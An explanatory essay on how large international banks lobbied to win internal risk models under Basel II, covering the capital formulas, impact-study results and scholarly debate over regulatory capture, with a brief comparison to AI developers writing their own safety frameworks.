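# Large banks' influence on Basel II's internal models as a precedent for AI self-regulation

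## What did Basel II let large banks do?

Basel II is an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold against losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published it in June 2004 to replace Basel I, the 1988 agreement. Under Basel I, a bank looked up the riskiness of each loan in a short official table. Basel II also allowed a bank, with its supervisor's approval, to base its capital requirement on its own estimates of how risky its borrowers were. Large international banks had lobbied for this permission for years, and smaller banks mostly lacked the resources to use it.

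Basel II is evidence about what happens when the firms with the most at stake help write rules that rely on their own estimates of risk. The same issue has come up in artificial intelligence, where leading developers promote laws that rely on safety documents they write themselves. Basel II is old enough to judge. A financial crisis began three years after its publication, while some countries were still putting it into law.

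### Capital and risk weights

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people. Suppose it has made 100 million of loans, funded by 92 million of deposits and borrowing and 8 million from its shareholders. If 5 million of the loans is never repaid, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors still get everything back. If 10 million is never repaid, the bank owes more than its remaining loans are worth. The shareholders' 8 million is the bank's capital, the funding that can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

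The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) separates expected losses from unexpected losses. Expected losses are the yearly average, which a bank covers through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. Capital is there to cover unexpected losses, the occasional peaks above that average.

If left to choose, a bank would probably hold less capital than the public would want. Shareholders' money costs a bank more than borrowed money, and *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2011) attributes this largely to debt's tax advantages and implicit government guarantee. For a very large bank, a tiny percentage cut in the capital requirement can be worth billions of dollars. Much of the damage from a bank's failure falls on outsiders. *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* (Weber, 2010) points to the taxpayers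 who fund a rescue and to the wider economy, which suffers when trouble builds up in the financial sector. A bank that estimates its own risk therefore has a constant incentive to underestimate it.

Regulators multiply the value of each asset a bank owns by a risk weight, because some assets are safer than others. A government bond, for example, is usually safer than a loan to a restaurant. The sum of these weighted values is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the capital requirement is 8% of that total under both Basel I and Basel II. A 100 million loan with a weight of 100% needs 100 million × 100% × 8% = 8 million of capital. With a weight of 50% the same loan needs 4 million, and with a weight of zero it needs none. A change in the weights can therefore halve a bank's capital requirement while the 8% stays the same.

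### Who agrees the rules

The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten, all rich economies, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disturbed currency and banking markets. Its members are central banks and supervisory authorities, and private banks have no seat. When the Committee wrote Basel II, its members came from thirteen countries: the eleven in the Group of Ten, plus Luxembourg and Spain. The Committee says it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

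Under the Basel Committee's charter, members decide by consensus, and their decisions have no legal force. Members undertake to put each standard into their own law through their own rule-making process, and they may adopt stricter rules. Basel I took effect in the United States through binding rules that four federal agencies completed in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. A bank can therefore argue against a standard twice, first in Basel and then in its own country.

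### Basel I and how banks got round it

In the early 1980s a debt crisis in Latin America left supervisors worried that the big international banks were running down their capital as their risks grew. They also suspected that banks in some countries were using thin capital to undercut competitors elsewhere. Basel I was meant to address both concerns and was deliberately simple. It had five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Loans to governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a weight of zero, loans to OECD banks 20%, home mortgages 50% and loans to private companies 100%. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) says that choosing the weights involved "broad-brush judgements", and some of the results were odd. A loan to the soundest manufacturer in Germany had five times the weight of a loan to a shaky German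 bank.

At first the accord seemed to work. In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review for the Committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) found that major banks' average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They could not tell how much of the rise came from the rules and how much from investors, who could now compare banks more easily.

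Within its 100% category, Basel I required banks to hold 8% capital against company loans of every credit rating. Patricia Jackson, who led that review, compared this requirement with estimates of risk in the Bank of England's *Bank Capital Standards* (2001). The Bank had used a credit risk model to estimate, for loans of each rating, the yearly loss that a portfolio would exceed in only 0.3% of cases. This loss was 0.13% of the portfolio for the best-rated loans (AAA), 2.95% for middling loans (BBB) and 24.01% for very weak ones (CCC). On these estimates, Basel I required about sixty times as much capital as needed against the safest company loans and a third of what was needed against the weakest.

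Banks could profit from that gap in two ways. They could replace safe, low-interest loans with risky, high-interest ones in the same category, which required no extra capital. Or they could securitise loans by bundling them and selling investors the right to the repayments, which removed the loans from the balance sheet and the capital calculation. Banks had most reason to sell safe loans, because the rules required more capital for them than their risk justified. Both practices are called regulatory arbitrage, which means cutting the capital requirement without a matching cut in risk.

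The evidence is better for securitisation than for swapping, on which Jackson and colleagues found the research thin and inconclusive. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had about $200 billion of securitised loans outstanding, excluding mortgages, equal to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Jackson and colleagues warned that banks also securitise for other reasons, but concluded that for certain banks the capital ratio was starting to lose its meaning. Supervisors would therefore have had a real problem to fix even without any lobbying.

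### The Basel II menu

Before Basel II, the Committee had already amended its rules in 1996 to let a bank set the capital for its trading positions with a value-at-risk (VaR) model. A VaR model estimates the trading loss that the bank should exceed on only a stated small share of days, such as one in a hundred. This was the first internal model in the Basel rules. An internal model is a bank's own statistical method for estimating its risk, and the result determines the bank's capital requirement.

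Pressure then grew on the Committee to accept similar models for whole portfolios of loans. It declined because it considered the step premature. Data on loan losses are much scarcer than data on market prices. Researchers at the Bank of England also found that actual losses exceeded the credit models' estimates far more often than they would have if the models had been accurate. In Basel II, the Committee let banks supply only some of the inputs to a model that regulators controlled.

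The agreement has three parts, or "pillars". Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital requirements. Under Pillar 2, supervisors review each bank's own assessment of its capital needs and demand more capital where the minimum is too low for that bank. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information about their risks and capital so that investors can put pressure on weak banks.

Banks choose their approach under Pillar 1. Under the standardised approach, regulators fix the weights, as in Basel I, but the weight for a company loan now depends on the company's rating from an outside credit rating agency. In the 2001 draft, these weights ran from 20% for the best ratings to 150% for the worst, with 100% for companies that had no rating. The unrated category was a weakness because in many countries few companies have a rating.

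The alternative is the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which comes in a foundation and an advanced version. It works with three quantities:

- The probability of default is the average share of borrowers in a rating grade who default within a year.
- The exposure at default is the amount a borrower will owe at that moment, including credit lines the borrower has yet to draw on.
- The loss given default is the percentage of that amount that the bank will fail to recover.

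The expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss given default and the exposure at default. A 100 million loan with a default probability of 1% and a loss given default of 40% has an expected loss of 400,000. For loans to companies, the work of estimating these figures is divided as follows.

| | Standardised | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower's riskiness | Outside rating agency | Bank | Bank |
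| Loss given default | No separate estimate | Regulators | Bank |
| Exposure at default | Regulators | Regulators | Bank |
| Weights, or the formula behind them | Regulators | Regulators | Regulators |
| Supervisor must approve the bank's method | No | Yes | Yes |

Banks therefore only partly set their own capital under Basel II, because regulators wrote the formula and set two important numbers in it. One is the confidence level of 99.9%, which means that a bank's losses should exceed its capital only once in a thousand years. The other is the correlation, which measures how much borrowers tend to get into trouble together. The formula gives the capital requirement as a percentage of the loan, which the rules convert into risk-weighted assets by multiplying by 12.5, the inverse of 8%. If the formula gives 4% for a 100 million loan, the loan adds 50 million to risk-weighted assets and needs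 4 million of capital, the same as a home mortgage of that size under Basel I.

The inputs still strongly affect the capital requirement. The requirement is directly proportional to the loss given default, so an advanced IRB bank that lowers this estimate from 40% to 20% halves the capital it needs for the loan. The division between the banks' part and the regulators' part was also less clear than the table suggests. The Basel Committee set the correlations for mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans by working backwards, partly from supervisors' records of losses and partly from large international banks' own calculations of capital. It also considered writing its own rule for how much worse recoveries become in a recession, but decided that banks' methods were still developing too fast for a single rule and asked advanced IRB banks to supply the figures themselves.

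The Committee expected errors and chose the high confidence level partly as a margin against them. Such a margin works well if some banks estimate too high and others too low, but it gives less protection if most estimate too low, as all their incentives encourage them to do.

Weber argues that regulators accepted this arrangement because finance had become too complex for supervisors to follow from outside, so they used the banks' own tools. He thinks the motive was credible but the result was flawed, because the arrangement was open to regulatory capture, in which regulated firms' influence leads to rules that serve them at the public's expense. Lall goes further, arguing that large banks did capture the negotiations.

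*Will Basel II Help Prevent Crises or Worsen Them?* (Finance & Development, 2008) presents opposing views of Basel II's closer link between capital and risk. Jesús Saurina of Spain's central bank called it a necessary improvement on Basel I, which required 8% capital for loans to any company, however indebted or unprofitable. Avinash Persaud, who had worked at JPMorgan, replied that regulation exists because banks and markets sometimes misjudge risk badly, and that a rule built on their measures will be wrong when they are. Saurina makes a strong case against Basel I, but he does not answer Persaud's objection to basing the rules on banks' and markets' estimates of risk.

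### The parallel with AI

Governments that want to regulate advanced AI face a similar gap in knowledge, because a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) usually knows more about its models than any public authority does. Such a company may have a safety framework, a document setting out how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does at each level of risk. A framework-based law requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework but lets them decide most of its content. Like an IRB bank, the developer measures the risk itself, and its measurement helps determine how strict the rules are for it. But under Basel II regulators set the formula and the 99.9% standard, whereas under a framework-based law the developer largely chooses the method and the thresholds too.

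## How did large banks win this permission?

Large banks won permission to use internal models in two stages. In 1995 and 1996 they persuaded the Basel Committee to accept banks' own estimates of trading losses. They then used similar arguments to win acceptance for their own ratings of borrowers, which the Committee wrote into its draft of January 2001. The Committee's papers record much of the first stage. Lall gives the fullest account of the second, but he relies on interviews for several of the most important steps because the Committee kept no public record of its meetings. He held these interviews between November 2008 and January 2009, when the financial crisis had given former regulators a reason to blame the banks for rules the regulators themselves had agreed to.

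### Trading losses, 1993 to 1996

Basel I required banks to hold capital against the risk that borrowers would default, but not against market risk, the risk that the bonds, shares or currencies a bank trades will change in price. In April 1993, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Treatment of Market Risks* proposed a capital requirement for market risk, which every bank would calculate using one standard method. The method took account of features such as a bond's maturity and credit rating.

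Large banks wanted to do the calculation themselves. They complained that the Basel Committee's formula was neither accurate nor flexible enough, The Independent reported. According to Lall, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of large international banks, objected in 1993 that the formula ignored the most "sophisticated" methods already in use. The Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) sets out the industry's case in more detail. Banks said that the formula gave too little credit for diversification, which reduces risk because a gain on one holding often offsets a loss on another. They also said that it gave them no reason to improve their risk management and would make them pay to measure the same risk twice, once for the regulators and once for themselves.

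The complaint about diversification had merit, since a bank with offsetting positions does carry less risk than a crude formula may suggest. But the banks wanted more than a better formula; they also wanted regulators to use the banks' own risk measurements to set capital requirements.

The Basel Committee studied this throughout 1994 and ran a test in the second half of the year. A task force made up a portfolio of about 350 trading positions, and fifteen banks from the major Group of Ten countries ran it through their own VaR models. Each bank estimated, as of the same date, the ten-day loss that the portfolio should exceed only one time in a hundred. The Committee described the raw results as "quite disparate". Some banks had misread the portfolio, and some used cruder methods than others to value options. After allowing for both problems, the task force found that slightly over half of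 the estimates were fairly close together, but the overall spread was still significant.

The remaining differences came largely from choices on which experts could reasonably disagree. Some banks estimated future price swings from a few months of past prices and others from several years. Some added up their risks from interest rates, currencies and shares, while others assumed these would partly offset each other. If VaR determined capital, two banks with identical holdings could face quite different requirements.

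The Committee nevertheless found the study "sufficiently reassuring", and in April 1995 it proposed to let banks use their models. Every bank would have to use the ten-day period and the 99% confidence level from the test, include at least a year of past prices, and multiply the result by at least three. A bank whose VaR had averaged 10 million over the previous sixty business days would normally need 30 million of capital. The Committee wanted this margin because the past is not always a good guide to the future and a bank may be unable to sell its holdings in a crisis.

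Bankers were delighted. "It is a great step forward," the head of one American bankers' association said in American Banker's *Basel Committee Drops Formula Approach to Weighing Market Risk*.

According to Lall, the change of mind began in March 1995, when the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, met the Committee's chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa of the Bank of Italy, at a social occasion. The two agreed to set up a strictly confidential "informal discussion" between banks and supervisors. Lall's source is an interview with Oliver Page, a former Committee member from Britain's Financial Services Authority. The Committee endorsed VaR models the following month, which Lall attributes to the new dialogue.

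The dates do not fit Lall's account well. The Committee had already tested the models in 1994, and a dialogue agreed in March could hardly have produced a detailed technical proposal by April. Lall's earlier version of the argument, *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (2009), says the Committee investigated the models "throughout 1994", after pressure from the IIF and from the Group of Thirty, an association of senior bankers. The open campaign of 1993 and 1994 probably did more to change the Committee's mind than the private talks. Still, the industry clearly had influence. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) says the main feature of the 1995 proposal was "to respond to the industry's request" to use in-house models.

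Some regulators also had their own doubts about the standard formula. American Banker's *Basel Committee to Grapple With Market Risk at Meeting* describes American banks and their regulators as less comfortable with it than the Europeans, who had already written a version of it into law.

The banks then tried to loosen the conditions. They objected mainly to the multiplier of three, which some considered unnecessary because they thought their models were so precise. The Committee refused to lower it and listed the models' weaknesses, including their inability to capture exceptional events. It also kept a minimum charge for risks specific to a single company or other issuer, such as default. Banks had offered little evidence that their models captured these risks for bonds.

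The banks got their way on diversification. The 1995 proposal had required them to add up their VaR for each broad type of risk, as if the worst outcomes would all happen together. The Committee preferred simple addition at the time because assumed correlations "might prove lenient" in severe market conditions. The final rules of January 1996 let banks use past correlations between the types instead, if their supervisor was satisfied with the method. Suppose a bank has a VaR of 10 million on interest rates and 10 million on shares. Simple addition gives 20 million, or 60 million of capital after multiplying by three. If the bank treats the two risks as unrelated, a common method takes the square root of 10² + 10², which is about 14.1 million, and the capital falls to about 42 million.

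The decision stood despite early evidence that the models could underestimate losses. By early 1999, when the Committee was writing its first draft of Basel II, banks were reporting losses on Russian bonds that their models had not anticipated. Bankers Trust, an American bank, had lost more than its one-day 99% VaR on five days in a single quarter, when less than one such day would be expected. Lall says that nobody on the Committee questioned the continued use of the models.

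### Ratings of borrowers, 1997 to 2001

By then the IIF had moved on to loans, which mattered far more for most banks' capital. In a November 1997 report, it argued that the Committee should recognise banks' own systems for measuring credit risk, the risk that borrowers default. It said these systems followed risk more closely than Basel I's arbitrary weights and that banks were already using them. Lall notes that the Committee first expressed interest in updating Basel I in response to this report. If so, the banks helped put the revision on the agenda as well as shape it.

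Economists at two of the Committee's most important member institutions were sceptical of internal ratings, which gave it reason for caution. The Committee announced its review of Basel I at a conference in September 1998, where Bank of England economists presented a study that found "significant hurdles" to using internal ratings because they lacked transparency. Also in 1998, William Treacy and Mark Carey of the Federal Reserve found that rating systems at large American banks were much less advanced than people had assumed.

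The Basel Committee's first draft of Basel II, published in June 1999, was cautious. Its main proposal was to link risk weights to the ratings of outside agencies. It discussed banks' internal ratings in only a few paragraphs, as a possibility for "some sophisticated banks". The Committee also promised that the new rules would at least maintain the overall level of capital in the banking system.

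The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represents derivatives dealers, strongly welcomed internal ratings but objected to the promise to preserve the level of capital. According to i-law's *ISDA answers Basel*, it contended that this promise conflicted with making the rules more sensitive to risk. The argument has some logic, because if banks really had less risk than Basel I assumed, a more accurate measure would lower their requirements. But it also shows that one of the main lobby groups wanted total capital to be allowed to fall, as well as a better measure.

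The campaign grew stronger in 2000. In February the IIF and ISDA published results from a joint testing programme, emphasising that the banks' credit models were robust and also, Lall points out, useful for "maximizing shareholder value". In April the IIF's chairman, Sir John Bond, publicly urged the Committee to recognise internal ratings, saying this would make banks more competitive by bringing their capital requirements closer to their actual risks. An official at Britain's Financial Services Authority told the press that more European regulators were "coming round to the view" that a large number of banks should qualify.

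Lall writes that by the middle of the year every member of the Committee had accepted the IIF's position, and that the working group on credit risk had begun informal work with the IIF on how to build internal ratings into the accord. His evidence for this shift is an interview with William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who chaired the Committee from 1998 to 2003. McDonough was as well placed as anyone to know, but no minutes exist to check his memory against.

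The second draft, in January 2001, set out the advanced IRB approach in full. In eighteen months, the approach had grown from a few paragraphs in the first draft to the centrepiece of the accord. The IIF counted it among seven areas in which the Committee had adopted the IIF's recommendations.

The banks got only part of what they asked for. The IIF wanted the Committee to recognise large banks' credit risk models, but regulators kept control of the formula.

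It is also hard to tell how much of the change lobbying caused. *Banking on the public* (Blom 2011) summarises a different account by Daniel Tarullo, a scholar of banking law who later joined the Federal Reserve's board. In Tarullo's view, the Federal Reserve and the private sector drove the process together, and the Committee's members were drawn into designing a theoretically ideal system and, in something like groupthink, stopped considering other options. *Policy preferences in financial governance* (Tsingou 2004), written while the accord was still being negotiated, suggests that regulators and large banks belonged to one policy community and fundamentally agreed. If either account is right, the IIF had less persuading to do than Lall's sequence implies. The published record fits all three explanations, since it shows what the banks asked for and what the Committee later did, but not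 what was said in between.

### The advantage of arriving first

Lall attributes the banks' success to timing. Making rules takes years, and some groups join in long before others. Early decisions become harder to reverse as people spend time and money on them that would be wasted if the decisions changed. Groups that join first therefore have more influence than equally determined groups that join later, an effect Lall calls first-mover advantage.

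He adds that the first to arrive will usually be those who know most about the regulators' plans, often through personal contacts. He also argues that timing matters only if the negotiators do not need meaningful approval at home, because a parliament that can reject a treaty gives latecomers a second chance.

Large banks had personal ties to the regulators. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, who chaired the Committee from 1977 to 1988, co-founded the IIF, which began in 1983. McDonough had spent 22 years at the First National Bank of Chicago and was a friend of Dallara's. The IIF also set up a Steering Committee on Regulatory Capital to advise on Basel II. Lall dates this to before the negotiations began in his later version, and to June 1999 in his earlier one. Even if June 1999 is right, the IIF was organised for the negotiations in the same month that the public first saw a draft.

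Outsiders had little chance of catching up. The Committee met in private four times a year and published no record of who attended, what they discussed or which outside interests they had consulted, as Patricia Jackson, a former member from the Bank of England, confirmed to Lall. Subcommittees did much of the technical drafting, often in close consultation with industry experts.

National approval did not make up for this. Legislators usually had to endorse the accord formally, but Lall argues that it was too technical for them to exercise real control. He may overstate the point, since national authorities could still decide how widely to apply the accord. Tsingou reports that American regulators chose to apply Basel II only to the ten or so largest banks because it would cost smaller ones too much. Those large banks still had permission to use their internal models.

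Most small banks noticed the advanced approach only when the second draft came out in 2001. Christopher Cole, vice-president of an association of American community banks (small local lenders), told Lall that his members got involved late and found the approach "already set in stone" because the large banks had convinced the Committee. This is the most vivid evidence for the first-mover argument, but Lall's two versions quote it differently. In the 2009 paper, an unnamed vice-president of a community bank association, also interviewed in Washington in January 2009, says that the approach was "already seen as the way to go". That wording is weaker, because opponents can still fight a proposal that most people favour.

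The written record provides firmer evidence. American community banks, Japanese regional banks and the central banks of India and China complained in their comments on the 2001 draft that the proposals favoured large banks in rich countries. According to Lall, the Committee made only minor changes to its credit risk approaches between that draft and the final accord of 2004. By then large banks had spent heavily on new systems, and the regulators were under pressure to finish. Abandoning the advanced approach would have meant discarding years of work on both sides.

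At a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, five major developing countries protested that the accord would put them at a competitive disadvantage. McDonough, who led the Committee, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". Lall attributes this account to an anonymous observer from the International Monetary Fund. If it is accurate, McDonough treated an objection to the substance of the rules as a threat to the timetable, two years before the rules were final.

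Lall's argument has some weak points. The 1999 draft was public, so small banks could have objected to internal ratings eighteen months earlier than most of them did. A few paragraphs about "some sophisticated banks" gave small lenders little cause for alarm, which supports Lall's argument. But the obstacle then was a lack of attention as much as a lack of access. Lall also plays down the role of money. He notes that the five most influential American banks held only 36% of the country's deposits and concludes that they owed their success to information rather than resources. But that is a large share for five banks in a country with thousands, and it takes money to keep experts in Washington and Basel for years.

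Some late objections succeeded. Blom mentions research in which Hans-Jürgen Bieling and Johannes Jäger acknowledge that the negotiators made concessions over small and medium-sized businesses, whose supporters feared that the new rules would make their loans more expensive. The first-mover argument explains the survival of the advanced approach better than it explains the accord's details, some of which were still open to negotiation.

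### Credit derivatives and securitised loans

ISDA's campaign against the "w factor" is a second case of lobbying that changed the accord, and the link between the lobbying and the result is easier to see here. The w factor was a proposed capital charge for the risks of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. A bank that buys one passes the default risk to the seller, but may still lose money if the seller cannot pay or a court does not enforce the contract. ISDA, which represented more than 860 institutions, argued that the charge was unjustified because losses on these trades had been minimal and the contracts were enforceable. The Committee dropped the charge in September 2001.

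ISDA was citing the record of a young market in mostly good years, which was little guide to a severe crisis. The *Financial Times* reported at the time that some members of the Committee had worried that certain derivatives concentrated risk instead of spreading it. One former member, from the American agency that insures bank deposits, later told Lall that the Committee "went too far on capital relief for the trading book", the holdings that a bank trades. The industry had convinced regulators that instruments such as credit derivatives were easier to sell and lost less money. "But in good times, it's hard to go against the banks," he added. He spoke anonymously and during the crisis, but he was admitting his own side's mistake, which makes him more credible than an outside critic.

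The banks also obtained lower risk weights for securitised loans, the bundles of loans they had used to get round Basel I. Reform of securitisation had been one of the main reasons for replacing Basel I. The 1999 draft gave the best-rated (AAA) slices a risk weight of 20%. The European Securitisation Forum, a trade group, called the weights planned for advanced IRB banks "excessive", and the IIF warned that the proposal was too strict and might disrupt a useful market. The Committee roughly halved the weights for these banks and then cut them further. By 2004 the weight for the safest AAA slices was 7%, so a bank holding 100 million of them needed 560,000 of capital instead of the 1.6 million required at 20%. Banks on the standardised approach still had to use the 20% weight, and the large banks that had securitised most received the lightest treatment.

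The Committee resisted the banks on other matters. Basel II introduced a charge for operational risk, the danger of losses from causes such as fraud or failed computer systems, and Blom notes that it did so "despite fierce opposition of the private sector". Researchers disagree about whether this mixed record amounts to regulatory capture. Young (2010), in *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, studied lobbying campaigns on Basel II internationally and in five countries, and found several important cases of influence. But success depended on a fragile combination of conditions, and conflict between businesses strongly affected it. Large and small banks disagreed about internal ratings, but according to Lall, the small banks joined the argument only after the Committee had decided.

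## How much capital did banks stand to save?

Large banks had a financial reason to campaign for internal models, because a lower capital requirement raises their shareholders' returns. For example, a bank might have 100 million of loans that earn 5% a year after running costs, and be able to borrow at 4%. The table compares its results with 8 million and with 4 million of capital.

| | 8 million of capital | 4 million of capital |
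|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 92 million | 96 million |
| Income from loans | 5.00 million | 5.00 million |
| Interest paid | 3.68 million | 3.84 million |
| Profit | 1.32 million | 1.16 million |
| Return on capital | 16.5% | 29% |
| Return on capital if the bank also loses 2 million on bad loans | −8.5% | −21% |

With half the capital, the bank makes slightly less profit but earns it on half as much shareholders' money. It can pay the other 4 million out to shareholders or use it to support more lending. The Basel Committee says in its explanatory note on the IRB formula that banks try to minimise capital because this frees resources for profitable investments. The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the same loss hurts shareholders far more when there is less capital to absorb it.

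That drawback underlies a standard reply to banks that call capital expensive. Shareholders in the bank with 8 million bear less risk on each unit they invest, so they should accept a lower return. Its lenders are safer too and should charge less interest. If both groups price risk correctly, the bank's total funding cost should be about the same whatever its mix of capital and debt. Weber notes that an ordinary company with a capital buffer shows creditors that it can pay its debts, and so raises money more cheaply.

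For banks, tax and government guarantees upset this balance. Interest on debt usually reduces a company's taxable profit, while dividends to shareholders do not. At a tax rate of 25%, replacing 4 million of capital with debt at 4% saves the bank in the table 40,000 a year in tax, which the government loses. The guarantees may matter more. Insured depositors and lenders who expect a government rescue have little reason to ask for more interest when the bank becomes riskier. The bank therefore keeps the gains from borrowing more and passes part of the risk to taxpayers.

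Lall writes that banks see any capital requirement above the level they would choose themselves as "regulatory taxation", but by the reasoning above, part of that "tax" only offsets a subsidy.

### From a bank's estimate to its capital requirement

Under the IRB approach, a bank could lower its requirement by making safer loans or by estimating that its existing loans were safer. The formula for loans to large companies, slightly rearranged, is:

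- K = [LGD × N(z) − PD × LGD] × m
- z = (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)
- R = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))
- m = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

K is the capital requirement as a share of the loan, PD is the probability of default, LGD is the loss given default, and M is the loan's remaining maturity in years. G converts a probability into a position on the normal distribution (the bell curve), and N does the reverse.

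The formula assumes that a company defaults when its assets become worth less than it owes. The value of those assets depends partly on the economy, which affects every borrower, and partly on events that affect only that company. The calculation has four steps, shown here for a loan with a default probability of 1%, a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

1. N(z) is the share of such borrowers that would default in a very bad year for the economy, the worst in a thousand. The correlation R measures how closely borrowers follow the economy, and for this loan it is about 0.19. The average default rate of 1% becomes about 14% in the bad year.
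2. Multiplying 14% by the loss given default of 45% gives a bad-year loss of 6.3% of the loan.
3. Subtracting the expected loss, which capital does not have to cover, leaves about 5.9% (the expected loss is 1% × 45% = 0.45%).
4. The maturity adjustment m raises the result by about 26%, because a borrower's finances have more time to deteriorate over a longer loan. For a one-year loan there is no increase.

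The result is a capital requirement of about 7.4%, or 7.4 million for a loan of 100 million. Multiplying 7.4% by 12.5 gives a risk weight of about 92%, which agrees with the 92.32% in the Committee's table in the 2006 text of Basel II, reprinted in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). The table below uses the risk weights from that source and adds the capital for a 100 million loan. Basel I required 8 million in every case.

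| Probability of default | Risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 19.65% | 1.6 million |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | 2.4 million |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | 4.0 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | 5.6 million |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | 7.4 million |
| 2.00% | 114.86% | 9.2 million |
| 5.00% | 149.86% | 12.0 million |
| 10.00% | 193.09% | 15.4 million |

A bank needed less capital than under Basel I for any large company with a default probability below about 1.3%, and more for riskier ones. If it lowered its estimate of that probability from 1% to 0.5%, it saved 1.8 million, or about a quarter of the requirement. An advanced IRB bank that also halved its estimate of loss given default would need only 2.8 million for the same loan, a saving of more than 60%.

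A supervisor would struggle to tell if a bank had halved its estimate of default probability. Suppose a bank has lent to 200 companies whose true default probability is 1% a year. It should see two defaults a year on average, compared with one if the probability were 0.5%. But even if the companies' defaults are unrelated, there is about a 40% chance of seeing one default or none in any given year at the true rate. More years of data make the difference easier to detect. Basel II normally required at least five years of data for these estimates, but supervisors could accept two at the start. This doesn't prove that banks shaded their estimates, but it does mean that a change too small to detect quickly could save a bank a lot of capital.

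The formula also simplifies by basing the capital for a loan only on that loan, whatever else the bank holds. The Basel Committee wanted this so that banks and supervisors in many countries could use the formula, which it calibrated for a bank with many small, varied loans. A bank that lent heavily to one industry would need the same capital for a given loan as a well-diversified bank, unless its supervisor demanded more under Pillar 2.

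### The American study

Regulators tested the effect of Basel II through Quantitative Impact Studies (QIS), in which banks calculated how the proposed rules would change their capital requirements. The fourth study, QIS-4, caused alarm in the United States. Four federal agencies began it in October 2004, and 26 institutions took part, all using the advanced approach. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), the institutions' combined capital requirement would fall by 15.5%, and half of them would have their individual requirements fall by 26% or more.

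The fall was steeper for Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, which consists mainly of shareholders' equity. The combined Tier 1 requirement fell by 22%, and the median reduction was 31%.

Loans secured on homes accounted for much of the change. The requirement fell by 61% for ordinary mortgages and by 74% for home equity lines, which let owners borrow against the value of their houses. These were the largest cuts, and they applied to American home loans, which were at the centre of the financial crisis three years later. The requirement rose by 66% for credit cards, and a new charge for operational risk offset about nine percentage points of the overall fall.

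The results also varied widely between banks. For loans to companies, banks and governments, a quarter of the institutions reported average risk weights of 21% or less, and another quarter reported 54% or more. To check whether some banks had safer borrowers, the agencies asked a group of participants for their estimates on the same large loans, which several banks had funded together. The capital requirements still differed significantly, and certain banks tended to produce lower figures than others across these loans. A similar comparison of mortgages matched on features such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value also showed material differences.

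The agencies concluded that data and methods accounted for more of the variation than differences in banks' portfolios. Some of the variation came from unfinished systems, which banks could improve. The rest came from choices that Basel II allowed, such as which years of data to use. This is the study's most damaging finding, because the case for internal models was that they would tie capital to risk. When two banks need different amounts of capital for the same loan, the difference reflects their methods.

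The size of the overall fall is less certain. Banks took part on a "best-efforts" basis, and supervisors did not check their figures. Only a handful had raised their loss estimates to allow for a recession, as Basel II required, and many had only short data histories that left out bad years. Both problems would make the capital requirement look too low. But few banks had systems that could identify all the collateral and guarantees that would reduce their requirements, and some chose cautious estimates where they lacked data, which would make it look too high. The agencies could not tell which errors were larger.

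The economy was also doing well in 2004. The previous study, QIS-3, was done in the weaker economy of 2002 and found that requirements would fall by only 6% for American participants, though it used less reliable data and an earlier version of the rules. The agencies estimated that requirements for some types of loan could vary by 20% or more over an economic cycle, so part of the 15.5% fall may have been temporary. This is only partly reassuring, because requirements that fall in good times rise in a recession, when banks find it hardest to raise capital.

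American banks also might not have been able to use the whole reduction, because they had to meet a separate leverage ratio that QIS-4 left out. This ratio compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. The agencies noted that it could become a more important constraint under Basel II.

### The international study

The Basel Committee had already decided in March 2005 to review the accord's calibration the following spring, and it organised a fifth study to supply the data, as the Basel Committee's *QIS 5* (2005) explains. Banks in 31 countries took part, and the Committee added some of the American results from QIS-4. Its main results concern what it called Group 1 banks, which were diversified, internationally active and had more than €3 billion of Tier 1 capital. The Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) gives these figures for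 Group 1 banks in the Committee's thirteen member countries:

| Approach | Banks supplying data | Average change in requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 30 | +1.7% |
| Foundation IRB | 43 | −1.3% |
| Advanced IRB | 62 | −7.1% |
| The approach each bank would most likely use | 82 | −6.8% |

The 82 banks include the 26 American institutions. Some banks supplied figures for more than one approach, so the first three rows overlap.

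QIS-5 also reported a much larger fall in required capital, 26.7% under the advanced approach, but this figure comes from just twelve banks in Group 2, the smaller or less international ones. Lall cites it as the upper end of the relief for advanced IRB banks and contrasts it with the 1.7% increase under the standardised approach, as evidence that Basel II favoured the largest banks over smaller rivals. But the 1.7% increase comes from the large banks of Group 1. The figures for the large banks alone suggest that they could expect to save about 7%.

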